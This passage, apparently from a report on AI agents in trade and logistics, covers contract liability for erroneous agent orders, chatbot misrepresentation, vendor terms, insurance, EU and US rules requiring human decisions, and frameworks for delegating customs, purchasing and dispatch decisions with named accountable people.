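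The *Quoine* majority's test was for deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the doctrine might apply to other systems. What a language model's developers knew during training has little bearing on a single order for pump seals. A court would do better to ask what the people running the system knew. The majority already allowed for this by counting what the person running an algorithm learns before the contract is made.

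American law may be more generous to the importer. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that did not bear the risk of its own mistake can sometimes avoid a contract that would be unconscionable to enforce, even if the other side had no reason to know of the mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), California's Supreme Court released a dealer from selling a used Jaguar for $25,995 after a newspaper mistakenly printed that price instead of $37,995. The dealer had not checked the proof. The importer could argue that its agent's error resembles the newspaper's. But the supplier has a strong argument that a company that lets software place orders without review has accepted the risk that some will be wrong.

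Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, which countries may leave out, would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the importer could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the importer did not expect it. An importer that had seen its agent confuse units before could have trouble meeting the first condition. If the supplier were in Germany or China, the UN sales convention would normally govern the sale, but it leaves most questions of mistake to national law.

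### False information from a chatbot

An AI system can also make its deployer liable without placing an order, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

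The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

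The case carries little weight as precedent because small-claims rulings do not bind higher courts. It also did not test disclaimers, because Air Canada never put in evidence the contract terms it relied on. Its reasoning still fits trade closely. If an importer's chatbot promises a customer that goods will clear customs by Friday, the importer can hardly expect the customer to check its website for a different date. But a court might require more care from a commercial customer than from a bereaved traveller before finding that the customer reasonably relied on the chatbot.

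Later cases on AI agents have mostly concerned other questions, and no leading judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a mistaken order by a language-model agent binds the buyer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a vendor of recruitment software could be liable under discrimination law as an agent of the employers that used it, and in 2025 it let age-discrimination claims go forward as a collective action. The ruling depends on how those statutes define an employer, but it shows that a vendor can sometimes owe duties directly to outsiders. In March 2026 another judge of the same court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users. She thought it likely that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the users'. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. A company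 whose agent buys through suppliers' websites should therefore check whether the sites' terms allow it.

### What the vendor pays

An importer bound by the order may still owe less than the full $117,000 for the surplus. If it cancels the next morning, before anything ships, the supplier generally has to deduct from its claim what it earns by selling the cartons to another buyer. A supplier with plenty of stock could have served both buyers, so it may instead claim its lost profit, which is $35,100 at $15 a carton.

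Whether the importer can recover this loss from the vendor depends mainly on their contract, because US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between contracting parties. Vendors' standard terms typically supply software "as is", with no promise that its output is correct, and cap liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the importer pays $1,500 a month, the cap is $18,000, and the importer bears the other $17,100 even if it proves that the vendor was at fault. Most standard terms also exclude lost profits and "indirect" losses. The vendor would probably argue that this exclusion covers the supplier's claim and that it therefore owes nothing.

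Vendors have a reasonable case for a cap. A firm that earns $18,000 a year from a customer cannot insure every order the customer's agent might place, and the customer decides how much the agent may spend. But the customer does not control changes to the underlying model. It makes sense for each party to bear the losses it was better placed to prevent. If the importer's stock file listed only "60", with no unit, the importer should pay for the pump seals. If it listed "60 cartons" and the agent ignored the unit, the vendor should pay at least part. The importer needs the agent's records to show which happened, so audit rights matter as much as the cap.

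| Clause | Common starting point | What the buyer should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No promise of accuracy | A maximum error rate, measured on the buyer's own orders, and a remedy if the system exceeds it |
| Authority | Customer answers for everything done through its account | Vendor pays when the system exceeds limits that the customer has set in it |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees | A higher cap for named failures, based on the largest order the agent can place |
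| Excluded losses | Lost profits and indirect losses | A list of recoverable items, such as cancellation charges, storage, freight and suppliers' claims |
| Indemnities | Vendor covers copyright claims; customer covers claims arising from its use | Vendor also covers outside claims that its own failures cause; customer's indemnity excludes them |
| Model changes | Vendor may change the model at any time | Advance notice, time to test, and a way to return to the earlier version |
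| Audit rights | Short-lived logs that the vendor controls | Access to inputs, outputs and model version for each order, in a format the buyer can export |
| Errors | Notice of security breaches only | Prompt notice of known faults, and help in answering regulators and customers |
| Other suppliers | No liability for the company that provides the model | Vendor answers for its model provider as it does for itself |
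| Insurance | No commitment | Proof of professional liability cover at least equal to the cap, without an AI exclusion |

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for a particular loss or claim. Customers often overlook the indemnity they give the vendor. If the supplier sued the vendor over the pallets, an unamended contract might require the importer to pay the vendor's costs. A small importer may have no power to change these clauses, but it can still compare vendors' terms and give the agent less authority when the vendor will not accept the risk. Courts offer limited help. English judges can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a vendor's standard terms, while American courts usually enforce caps between businesses unless they are unconscionable.

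### Insurance

Most of the importer's policies would not cover the loss on the surplus pump seals. General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain other harms to outsiders, and a surplus of sound goods is none of these. Cyber policies mainly cover attacks and system failures, but this agent used access that the importer had given it. The vendor's professional liability policy may pay, but only for what the vendor legally owes, so the contract's $18,000 cap also limits the insurer's payment.

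Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI more broadly. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for claims arising from generative AI to their general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so a company has to check its own policy at each renewal.

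In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist cover for AI errors. The policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 99% of orders right in testing. A fall to 90% might trigger a payout, but one disastrous order within the expected 1% of errors might not. A buyer worried about single large losses should ask how the policy treats them.

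### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage that a defective product causes, even if it was not careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

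The directive would not compensate the importer for its surplus, even if the importer had bought the agent for a European branch. Only natural persons can claim under it, for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If faulty software made a warehouse robot drop a pallet on a worker, the worker could claim against the manufacturer for the injury, but the company could not use the directive to claim for the crushed stock or the lost day's trade.

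A trading company is more likely to be a defendant under the directive. If the manufacturer of a defective product is based outside the EU, the company that imports the product into the EU is also liable. An importer of AI-controlled machinery therefore needs an indemnity from the manufacturer and some assurance that the manufacturer could pay.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove. It would have given claimants access to evidence and created a presumption that certain failures had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs these claims. The directive would not have replaced a well-drafted vendor contract, since it dealt only with claims outside contract.

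### Whether a contract can shift responsibility

A vendor that offers to "take responsibility" for its agent's decisions can usually offer only money. In the pump parts case, an indemnity could oblige the vendor to reimburse the importer for the $2,000 in missing duty. US customs would still bill the importer, which would bear the cost if the vendor had gone bankrupt. Article 10 of the model law states the general principle that using an automated system does not by itself relieve a party of the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

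Customers, like regulators, are not parties to the vendor's contract. If Air Canada had held a full indemnity from a chatbot vendor, it would still have owed Moffatt the $812.02, though it could have recovered the money from the vendor afterwards.

Some statutes let the parties choose who bears a duty, as when a broker agrees to act as importer of record. Unlike a clause in a software licence, such an agreement transfers the duty, because the law provides for it, and replaces the first party with another person or company that the authorities can pursue.

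A company cannot always pass the financial loss from a penalty on to someone else. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket chain from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the law had imposed the penalty on the company for its own breach. A vendor's promise to pay an importer's fines could fail for the same reason, depending on the country and how far the importer was itself at fault. Promises to cover duty, storage costs and suppliers' claims are much less likely to have this problem, so the contract should list them separately from penalties.

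## Sorting trade and logistics decisions by how far they can be delegated

A company that keeps its legal duties whatever its vendor promises has to choose carefully which decisions to delegate to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about everyday tasks such as booking travel. Respondents were more willing to automate a task if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for it or expected to save money. These factors are a poor guide for the company because they have little to do with what happens when the agent is wrong.

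### Six questions to ask of each decision

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The most useful ones in trade are how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, how easily someone can check the result, how uncertain the inputs are, and how much the task depends on context. The six questions below cover these and add two points from law.

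1. *Does the decision have legal effect?* A customs entry, a purchase order and a licence application do, while a sales forecast does not. If the law says that a person must take the decision, the system can only prepare it.
2. *Can the company reverse it, and until when?* The answer should be a date or a time of day. A US importer can usually correct an entry summary until 300 days after entry or 15 days before customs is due to settle the duty, whichever comes first. A carrier may accept cancellations only until six in the evening. Once a sanctioned buyer has collected the goods, it is too late.
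3. *How large is the worst loss?* An agent that usually places $3,000 orders can still place one for $120,000, as the importer's agent did with the pump seals. The estimate should also allow for the system repeating the error.
4. *How soon would an error show?* Planners notice an empty shelf within days. A wrong tariff code may stay hidden until an audit, and the US government normally has five years to sue for a penalty over a negligent one.
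5. *Does it depend on facts outside the data?* A buyer who hears that a supplier is about to lose its factory lease knows something that the ordering system does not contain.
6. *Does it affect a person's work or rights?* Cutting a driver's hours does, and so does refusing to sell to an individual whose name resembles one on a sanctions list.

Being able to reverse a decision helps little if people find the error too late. The importer can limit its loss on the pallets by cancelling the order before they ship, but only if somebody checks it by then. The importer underpays duty on the misclassified pump parts by $200,000 a month, so if an audit finds the error only after a year, it owes $2.4 million, even though it could still correct most of the entries.

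The answers suggest which of the four forms of involvement to use: advice, approval, supervision, or rules and audit. If the law requires a person to decide, or important facts are missing from the data, the system should at most advise. If a serious loss would be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it, a person should approve each action beforehand. Supervision is enough when someone would notice an error in time to reverse it. If a spending limit or similar rule keeps every loss small, the system can act alone, but people should audit it more often the longer errors stay hidden.

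It often helps to split a decision into its possible actions before sorting it, since stopping a shipment is usually easier to undo than releasing one. The cost of oversight also matters, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that a high-consequence task can need such rigorous monitoring that a human delegate is cheaper than an AI system.

A company should record how it has sorted its decisions and expect to revise that record. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, proposes a registry that lists each delegated task with its level of autonomy, the reasons and past performance. According to the framework, organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more, so taking a task back from the system should be routine and carry no stigma.

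### The questions applied to twelve decisions

Only part of the last column below reflects legal requirements. The rest is a judgement about what is prudent for a company like the example importer or for the customs administration it deals with.

| Decision | What matters most | What the system may do alone | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff classification | Customs accepts corrections for months, but errors stay hidden | Reuse an approved code for an unchanged product; draft codes for others | The code for a new or changed product; answers to customs queries |
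| Origin | Depends on suppliers' materials and processes | Collect supplier declarations, compare them with the rules and flag gaps | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Valuation | Relevant payments may not appear on the invoice | Copy prices, convert currencies and apply approved adjustments | Royalties, free tooling, and prices between related companies |
| Possible sanctions match | Nobody can undo a completed sale, and liability does not require fault | Hold the order; clear it only if verified identifiers meet a strict written rule | Every other release; what to do with money already received |
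| Routine replenishment | Small orders, and errors that show quickly | Order known items from approved suppliers within limits | Orders above the limits, new items and unusual units |
| Choice of supplier | A long commitment that depends on facts outside the data | Compare bids; divide orders among approved suppliers within agreed shares | Adding or dropping a supplier |
| Carrier selection | Small price differences, and usually time to cancel | Book approved carriers at agreed rates | New carriers and unusually valuable cargo |
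| Rerouting | May change borders, paperwork and promises to customers | Reserve cancellable space; switch between approved routes | Any route that affects customs, licences or a customer's delivery date |
| Dangerous goods | An error can kill | Check documents and block loads that do not belong together | Classification, packing and the declaration, by someone with training |
| Customs inspection and release | The state can stop a company's goods | Score declarations, select some for inspection and release low-risk ones | Seizures, penalties and disputed findings |
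| Driver dispatch | Single jobs matter little, but the pattern determines pay | Assign jobs within safety and working-time limits | The rules for sharing out work; complaints and large losses of work |
| Driver dismissal | A person's livelihood | Gather the records | The dismissal itself, after hearing the driver |

Customs valuation can require information that isn't on the invoice, even though the invoice price makes it look like the most mechanical of the customs decisions. Suppose an importer gave its supplier a $60,000 mould to make 30,000 pump castings. US customs law normally adds the mould's cost to the value of the goods, which comes to $2 per casting, so a system that reads only invoices would undervalue all 30,000.

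Origin has a similar problem. If a factory replaces a Mexican component with a Chinese one, the finished pump may keep its tariff code and price but no longer qualify for a lower duty rate under a trade agreement. US-PECC's *Enabling AI for Trade Facilitation in the APEC Region* (2026) describes AI tools for origin as considerably less mature than those for classification, partly because each agreement has its own rules.

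With dangerous goods, a signature is weak evidence that a person made the decision. US rules require someone at the shipper, or its agent, to sign a certification on the shipping papers, but they allow a mechanical signature. A company could meet this requirement even if its software missed the lithium battery inside a pump controller, so the company has to make sure separately that a trained employee has checked the goods.

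### A possible sanctions match

Suppose an individual in Serbia orders $60,000 of pumps and pays a deposit, and the screening model scores his name at 0.86 for similarity to a name on the US sanctions list. The system can hold the order without a person's approval, because a day's delay usually does little harm if the match is false, whereas shipping to a sanctioned buyer breaks the law even if the company was careful.

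Cancelling a suspicious order and refunding the deposit may be illegal, even though it looks cautious. A US company that holds money belonging to someone whose assets the government has blocked must generally freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. Returning the money would be a prohibited transaction. An agent with permission to reject and refund suspicious orders could therefore cause a sanctions breach.

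Deciding when to release the order is harder. Many alerts concern people who only share a name with someone on the list, and an analyst who has to clear dozens a day can't spend long on each. The company could let the system clear an alert when verified documents show that the buyer's date of birth and place of birth both differ from the listed person's. But some entries on sanctions lists have approximate dates or lack details, so the system should send a case to the analyst whenever either identifier is missing or uncertain. If the buyer is a company, the analyst must also check whether sanctioned persons own half or more of it, and that information may be in a foreign register the screening tool doesn't cover.

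### Rerouting a shipment

A container of pump parts is waiting in Busan for a ship to Los Angeles when a strike closes the port there. The importer's agent finds space on a ship to Vancouver and a lorry to take the parts from there to the importer's warehouse. The new route costs $2,000 more and saves nine days. This is a routine freight decision, but the goods now cross Canada before they enter the United States. Somebody has to arrange customs transit through Canada, tell the broker that the entry port has changed, and check that the insurance covers the new route.

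The shipping line allows free cancellation until six in the evening, but a mistake in the transit papers would show only when the container reaches Canada two weeks later. The chance to cancel is of little use unless somebody reviews the plan that afternoon. The agent can reserve the space by itself, and a planner can confirm or cancel it before six. If the agent had moved the container to another approved ship bound for Los Angeles, with no effect on a customer's delivery date, it could also have confirmed the booking itself.

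Executives interviewed by TechTarget set a similar limit on delegation. David Vallejo of the software company SAP said businesses still want a person involved, mainly to give approval, when a decision affects several companies and commitments to customers. They can leave many lower-impact decisions to the system. Josh Medow, who runs the medical shipping company Mercury, does not expect to let AI handle problems such as a delayed flight from Boston to London autonomously in the near future. His staff may have to find other carriers, weigh the customer's options, and update the customs broker and the recipient. These are a few executives' opinions, but a company can write a practical test into an agent's rules based on how many outside parties would have to change their plans.

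### Dispatching drivers

A single decision to send the nearest free van to collect a parcel carries little risk, because a dispatcher can change it within a minute, but a driver's income depends on hundreds of such decisions. Suppose a courier does 40 jobs a week at €15 each, and the system reduces the number by 10% every week because customers have rated him poorly. After ten weeks he has about 14 jobs a week and earns roughly €210 instead of €600, even though nobody has dismissed him and no single assignment looks wrong.

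A person therefore needs to look at each driver's hours and pay over several weeks. A person should also decide whether a poor rating or a refused job may count against a driver at all, since the driver may have refused because the load was unsafe. Gig workers told researchers that ratings and bonuses had pushed them to accept unsafe work, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

The system can still do the matching. If it uses only distance, vehicle size and legal driving hours, the main risk is an inefficient route. Once it also uses a driver's past behaviour, the matching is partly staff management, and the company has to treat it as such.

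### Where the law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

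Adding a person at the end of the process does not always take a decision outside article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown more than symbolic human involvement in deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a haulier nearly always drops drivers with low scores, the score may count as the automated decision. So evidence on when reviewers override scoring systems, and whether they are right to, matters legally as well as commercially.

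The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for work that companies organise through digital platforms. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The courier who lost two-thirds of his jobs could argue that the system's decisions did equivalent harm. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions.

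The directive can apply to more than the best-known delivery apps. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions for a digital labour platform: it provides a service at least partly by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems. A haulier that takes bookings through an app and dispatches its drivers automatically might meet all four, but a company that only moves its own goods probably would not.

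Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing an analysis by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. For now, German couriers must rely mainly on the GDPR, which applies without national legislation, and on existing German law.

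Estonia's new law, for example, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and gives platforms 14 days to respond to a request for review by correcting the error or paying compensation (ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*). Estonia adopted only the minimum that the directive requires, after lobbying by platforms such as Bolt.

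California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers a narrower group of decisions. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the act does not define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to settle what it means.

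Suppose software reports a warehouse worker for frequent absence. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the report against her. This example comes from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, which gives the starting date as 1 January 2027. Other law-firm summaries give 1 July 2027, so an employer should confirm the date or prepare for the earlier one.

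The new act would not help the courier whose jobs dwindled. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the act covers only disciplining and dismissing employees. An employer could comply with it and still let software decide who gets the profitable routes. A 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed would have covered job assignments and independent contractors.

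In the EU, the AI Act will regulate some of these dispatch decisions. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Sending the nearest van would not normally fall into this class, but giving the best routes to drivers with high scores would. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and inform workers before using such a system. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, but the GDPR's restrictions already apply.

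### How customs administrations use AI

Most of these rules protect individuals, so a trading company can't use them to demand that a customs officer, rather than a computer, decide whether to inspect its container. EU customs law requires authorities to base their controls, apart from random checks, primarily on electronic risk analysis.

Under Recital 59 of the AI Act, AI systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A system that chooses which declarations to check for unpaid duty would normally fall outside that class, but one that customs investigators use to evaluate evidence in a smuggling prosecution could fall within it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create exemptions by themselves, so an authority still has to check the system's purpose against the articles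 and annexes.

The World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025) warns more broadly that the high-risk rules "could include" customs systems for risk assessment or fraud detection. The organisation, which represents customs administrations worldwide, produced the report through its Smart Customs Project with funding from China Customs. The report did not go through formal approval and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views.

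The report recommends that officers review and validate what AI systems propose. Officers may know about a political crisis or an unusual trade practice that the model has not encountered, and they can explain a decision to a trader when a complex model can't. They can also notice bias that a model has learned from past inspections. The report treats AI as advisory and leaves responsibility with the officers, but it acknowledges that liability for AI-driven decisions is an open question.

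It also recognises that human review creates a risk of bias and corruption, and asks for an integrity policy alongside that review. If an officer can release any container the system has selected for inspection, a smuggler has a reason to bribe that officer. Customs can reduce this risk by letting the software select containers and requiring a second officer to approve any release without inspection.

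US-PECC, the American committee of a non-profit policy network for the Pacific region, argues in its August 2026 study that AI should not be "legally autonomous". Customs decisions can impose duties, detain goods and lead to penalties, so people should remain accountable for those that determine legal outcomes. US-PECC recommends that administrations start with reliable data and analytics, then move through decision support and assisted automation to agents under close control. They should expand a system's autonomy based on testing, limited tasks, audits and operating experience. This gradual approach fits the current low level of adoption. A 2026 survey by two regional bodies, cited in the study, found that economies in Asia and the Pacific had implemented less than 15% of the AI measures surveyed, with subregions ranging from about 1% to 40%. In a July 2024 World Customs Organization survey,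 only 12 members had fully adopted AI or machine learning, and 88 of the 116 administrations that replied were still developing or considering it.

These figures make a cautious approach reasonable, but they also mean there is little operating experience to test it against. The study also doesn't distinguish clearly enough between being accountable for a system's decisions and approving each one. People can be accountable without approving every decision. Customs administrations have long used automated rules to send low-risk consignments through a green channel without inspection, and release has legal consequences for the trader. An administration that receives 100,000 declarations a day would need more than 400 officers to spend two minutes on each. It makes more sense to let software release low-risk goods, inspect a random sample to find out what it misses, and have officers decide on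 seizures and penalties.

Korea is among the more advanced users of AI in customs. The OECD's *Strengthening Supply Chains through Efficiency, Resilience, AI and Environmental Performance* describes how the Korean customs service uses AI to profile risky cargo and traders, analyse X-ray images, predict tariff codes and check whether certificates of origin are authentic. The service adopted these tools while the value of the country's cross-border online trade more than tripled between 2015 and 2025. The tools depend on decades of work on digital documents and connected systems. Elsewhere, according to the OECD, automation remains one of the hardest parts of border reform, and AI is unlikely to achieve much where ordinary automation has stalled.

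### The argument from response time

Companies have a stronger reason than customs administrations to let systems act before a person approves, because the best alternatives may disappear while they wait. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) argues that AI agents can detect a disruption, choose a response and carry it out in minutes, a process that once took days. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software of this kind. Gieger and Metzger warn that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and they do not claim that autonomy automatically makes supply chains more resilient.

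The Vancouver booking shows when an agent should act without waiting for approval. Suppose the strike begins at night, while the importer's planner is asleep, and the shipping line does not allow free cancellation. If the agent waits until morning for her approval, there is a 20% chance that another company takes the space and the importer has to spend $5,000 more, so waiting costs $1,000 on average. Suppose also that 4% of the agent's choices are bad, each bad choice costs $10,000, and the planner would catch half of them. Her review would save 0.04 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $200 on average, so the agent should book at once. If a bad choice could cost $200,000, for instance because the container holds dangerous goods, her review would save $4,000 on average and the agent should wait.

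The importer may be able to avoid most of the cost of waiting and still have a person review bookings. It could pay someone to be on call and approve urgent bookings within fifteen minutes, or it could use reservations that can be cancelled. The case for full autonomy is strongest when neither option is available, or when the importer handles too many small disruptions for people to approve each response.

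Agents may also be least reliable when speed matters most. Chris Burchett of the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder told TechTarget that systems can reliably automate structured work such as loading and routing trucks, but that AI agents have limits when conditions differ from those they were programmed for. A port strike changes conditions in this way, so an agent's record on ordinary days is weak evidence of its error rate during a strike, and the 4% in the example could be much too low.

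The advantage of acting first may shrink as more companies use similar agents. Gieger and Metzger warn that systems with similar data and logic could seek the same suppliers, transport capacity or stock at once. If fifty importers' agents each try to book one of the last twenty spaces to Vancouver within a minute, thirty will fail however fast they are, and freight prices may rise for everyone. An importer can prepare by approving several alternative routes and setting the highest price its agent may pay for each.

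## Naming the accountable people and giving them the means to act

Somebody has to approve an agent's alternative routes and set the highest price it may pay, and somebody has to answer for those choices if they prove wrong. If the importer's policy makes "the customs team" responsible for its classification system without naming anyone, everyone on the team can reasonably assume that a colleague is checking the pump parts. The company has to name individuals, agree what each of them answers for, and make sure they are able to do the job.

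### Dividing accountability among five people

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a division of roles for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents. The owner of the business process is accountable for its results, IT for connecting the system, security staff for its permissions, and management for any decision to expand its use. Koch and Wellbrock did no fieldwork and acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real companies. The framework also makes the process owner accountable for monitoring quality, so she checks her own results. Barings collapsed partly because Leeson controlled the record of his own trades, so the importer should add an auditor from outside the process owner's department.

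| Role | At the importer | Decides | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who permits the use | Chief operating officer | Whether to use the system, and how much staff time to spend on checking it | The choice to use it, and enough people to check it |
| Owner of the decision | Head of customs | Which products the system may classify alone | The codes on all entries |
| Maintainer | Trade systems manager | When to install a new version, and who has access | A system that runs as approved and keeps complete records |
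| Reviewer | Classification specialist | Whether to accept, change or reject a code in the cases she receives | Her judgement in those cases |
| Auditor | A finance manager with customs training | Which filed entries to re-examine | Reporting what the others missed |

The head of customs answers for every wrong code, even one she never saw, because she chose what the system could classify alone. The others answer for their own part. A specialist who approved the pump parts code without opening the product drawing has to explain why, and so does the trade systems manager if he installed a new version of the model without first trying it on test products. If the specialists asked twice for another colleague and the chief operating officer refused, the directors should question him.

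A small company can combine some of these roles. For instance, the head of customs can review difficult cases herself. But no one should audit entries they reviewed or entries that came from a system they maintain. A company with only two customs employees could pay an outside customs lawyer to check a few dozen entries each quarter.

The system also needs its own login, or nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether it or a person chose a code. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's. If the system works under a specialist's account, she may have to answer for codes she never saw.

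### A one-page delegation record

Koch and Wellbrock recommend a one-page "agent charter" that sets out an agent's purpose, users, data sources, permitted and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. They consider an agent not ready if the company cannot describe what the agent may do, what it must never do, and how people would detect and correct a failure. The importer's record for its classification system, which uses invented names, adds a deputy, an expiry date and the people who can withdraw the authority.

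| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision delegated | Assigning US tariff codes to import entry lines |
| Scope | The 100 product families for which a specialist has approved a code |
| The system may | Match a line to a family and send the approved code to the broker; draft codes for other products |
| The system may not | Change an approved code, answer customs queries, decide origin or value, or pass the task to another AI system |
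| Limits | $500,000 of goods per family before a specialist checks the code again; tested software version only |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of customs |
| Deputy | Peter Lund, customs manager, with the same powers when the owner is absent |
| Permitted by | Chief operating officer |
| Escalation to a specialist | The product is new; its description, material or use has changed; no family clearly fits; the tariff has changed; or the broker or CBP questions the code |
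| Response | A specialist decides within one working day, and the line waits until then |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027; ends early if the vendor changes the model or the owner leaves her post |
| Who may withdraw the authority | The owner, deputy or chief operating officer for all products; any specialist for one family |
| Who may restore it | The owner or deputy, after recording the reason |
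| After withdrawal or expiry | The system only drafts; staff use the list of approved codes and specialists classify everything else |

The $500,000 limit is based on a loss that the chief operating officer has agreed to risk. If the system applies a 2% duty rate to pump parts instead of 6%, the company underpays $20,000 on $500,000 of goods, and the maximum penalty for negligence is another $40,000. The company imports $5 million of pump parts a month, so a specialist has to check their code ten times a month, which takes less than two hours at ten minutes a check. A product family with $50,000 of imports a month would take ten months to reach the limit, so the authority would expire first.

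More people can stop the system than can restart it, because stopping it creates some manual work, while restarting it too early could repeat an error in dozens of entries. A specialist who suspects an error in one family can suspend the system for that family without asking permission. The expiry date also means the owner has to review the arrangement. Without one, the system could keep the authority that a former head of customs gave it years ago, when it ran a different model.

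In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital development ministry (MDDI) called its guidance the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that companies should tie each agent to a supervising user or department, which authorises its actions, and allocate duties to people inside and outside the organisation throughout the agent's life. The importer would do better to name a person than a department, because a department can leave a question unanswered without any one person having ignored it. Singapore updated the framework on 20 May 2026 after comments from industry. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version includes case studies and covers automation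 bias, third-party agents and systems that combine several agents.

Tomašev and colleagues focus on agents that delegate to one another. Suppose the importer's purchasing agent asks a forwarder's agent to arrange freight, and the forwarder's agent hires a haulier's agent. Each agent should pass on only the permissions that the next part of the task requires, so the haulier's agent could see the pickup address but not the importer's supplier prices. At certain points, which Tomašev and colleagues call "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Each agent also checks the one it hired and passes a signed report back up the chain.

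The firebreak is useful because the importer can't be expected to investigate haulier software it has never heard of. But an agent cannot pay for a lost container, so the forwarder would have to accept the liability in a contract and have enough money or insurance to cover it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put money into escrow before starting work, but a company or person would have to supply that money. Their scheme is meant for future markets in which agents hire each other, and they report no trial of it. Singapore's guidance is easier to use now because it starts with an organisation and its suppliers. If the importer uses a single classification system, it can still adopt one rule from Tomašev and colleagues and forbid the system to pass the task on.

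### Whether anyone can fairly answer for a learning system

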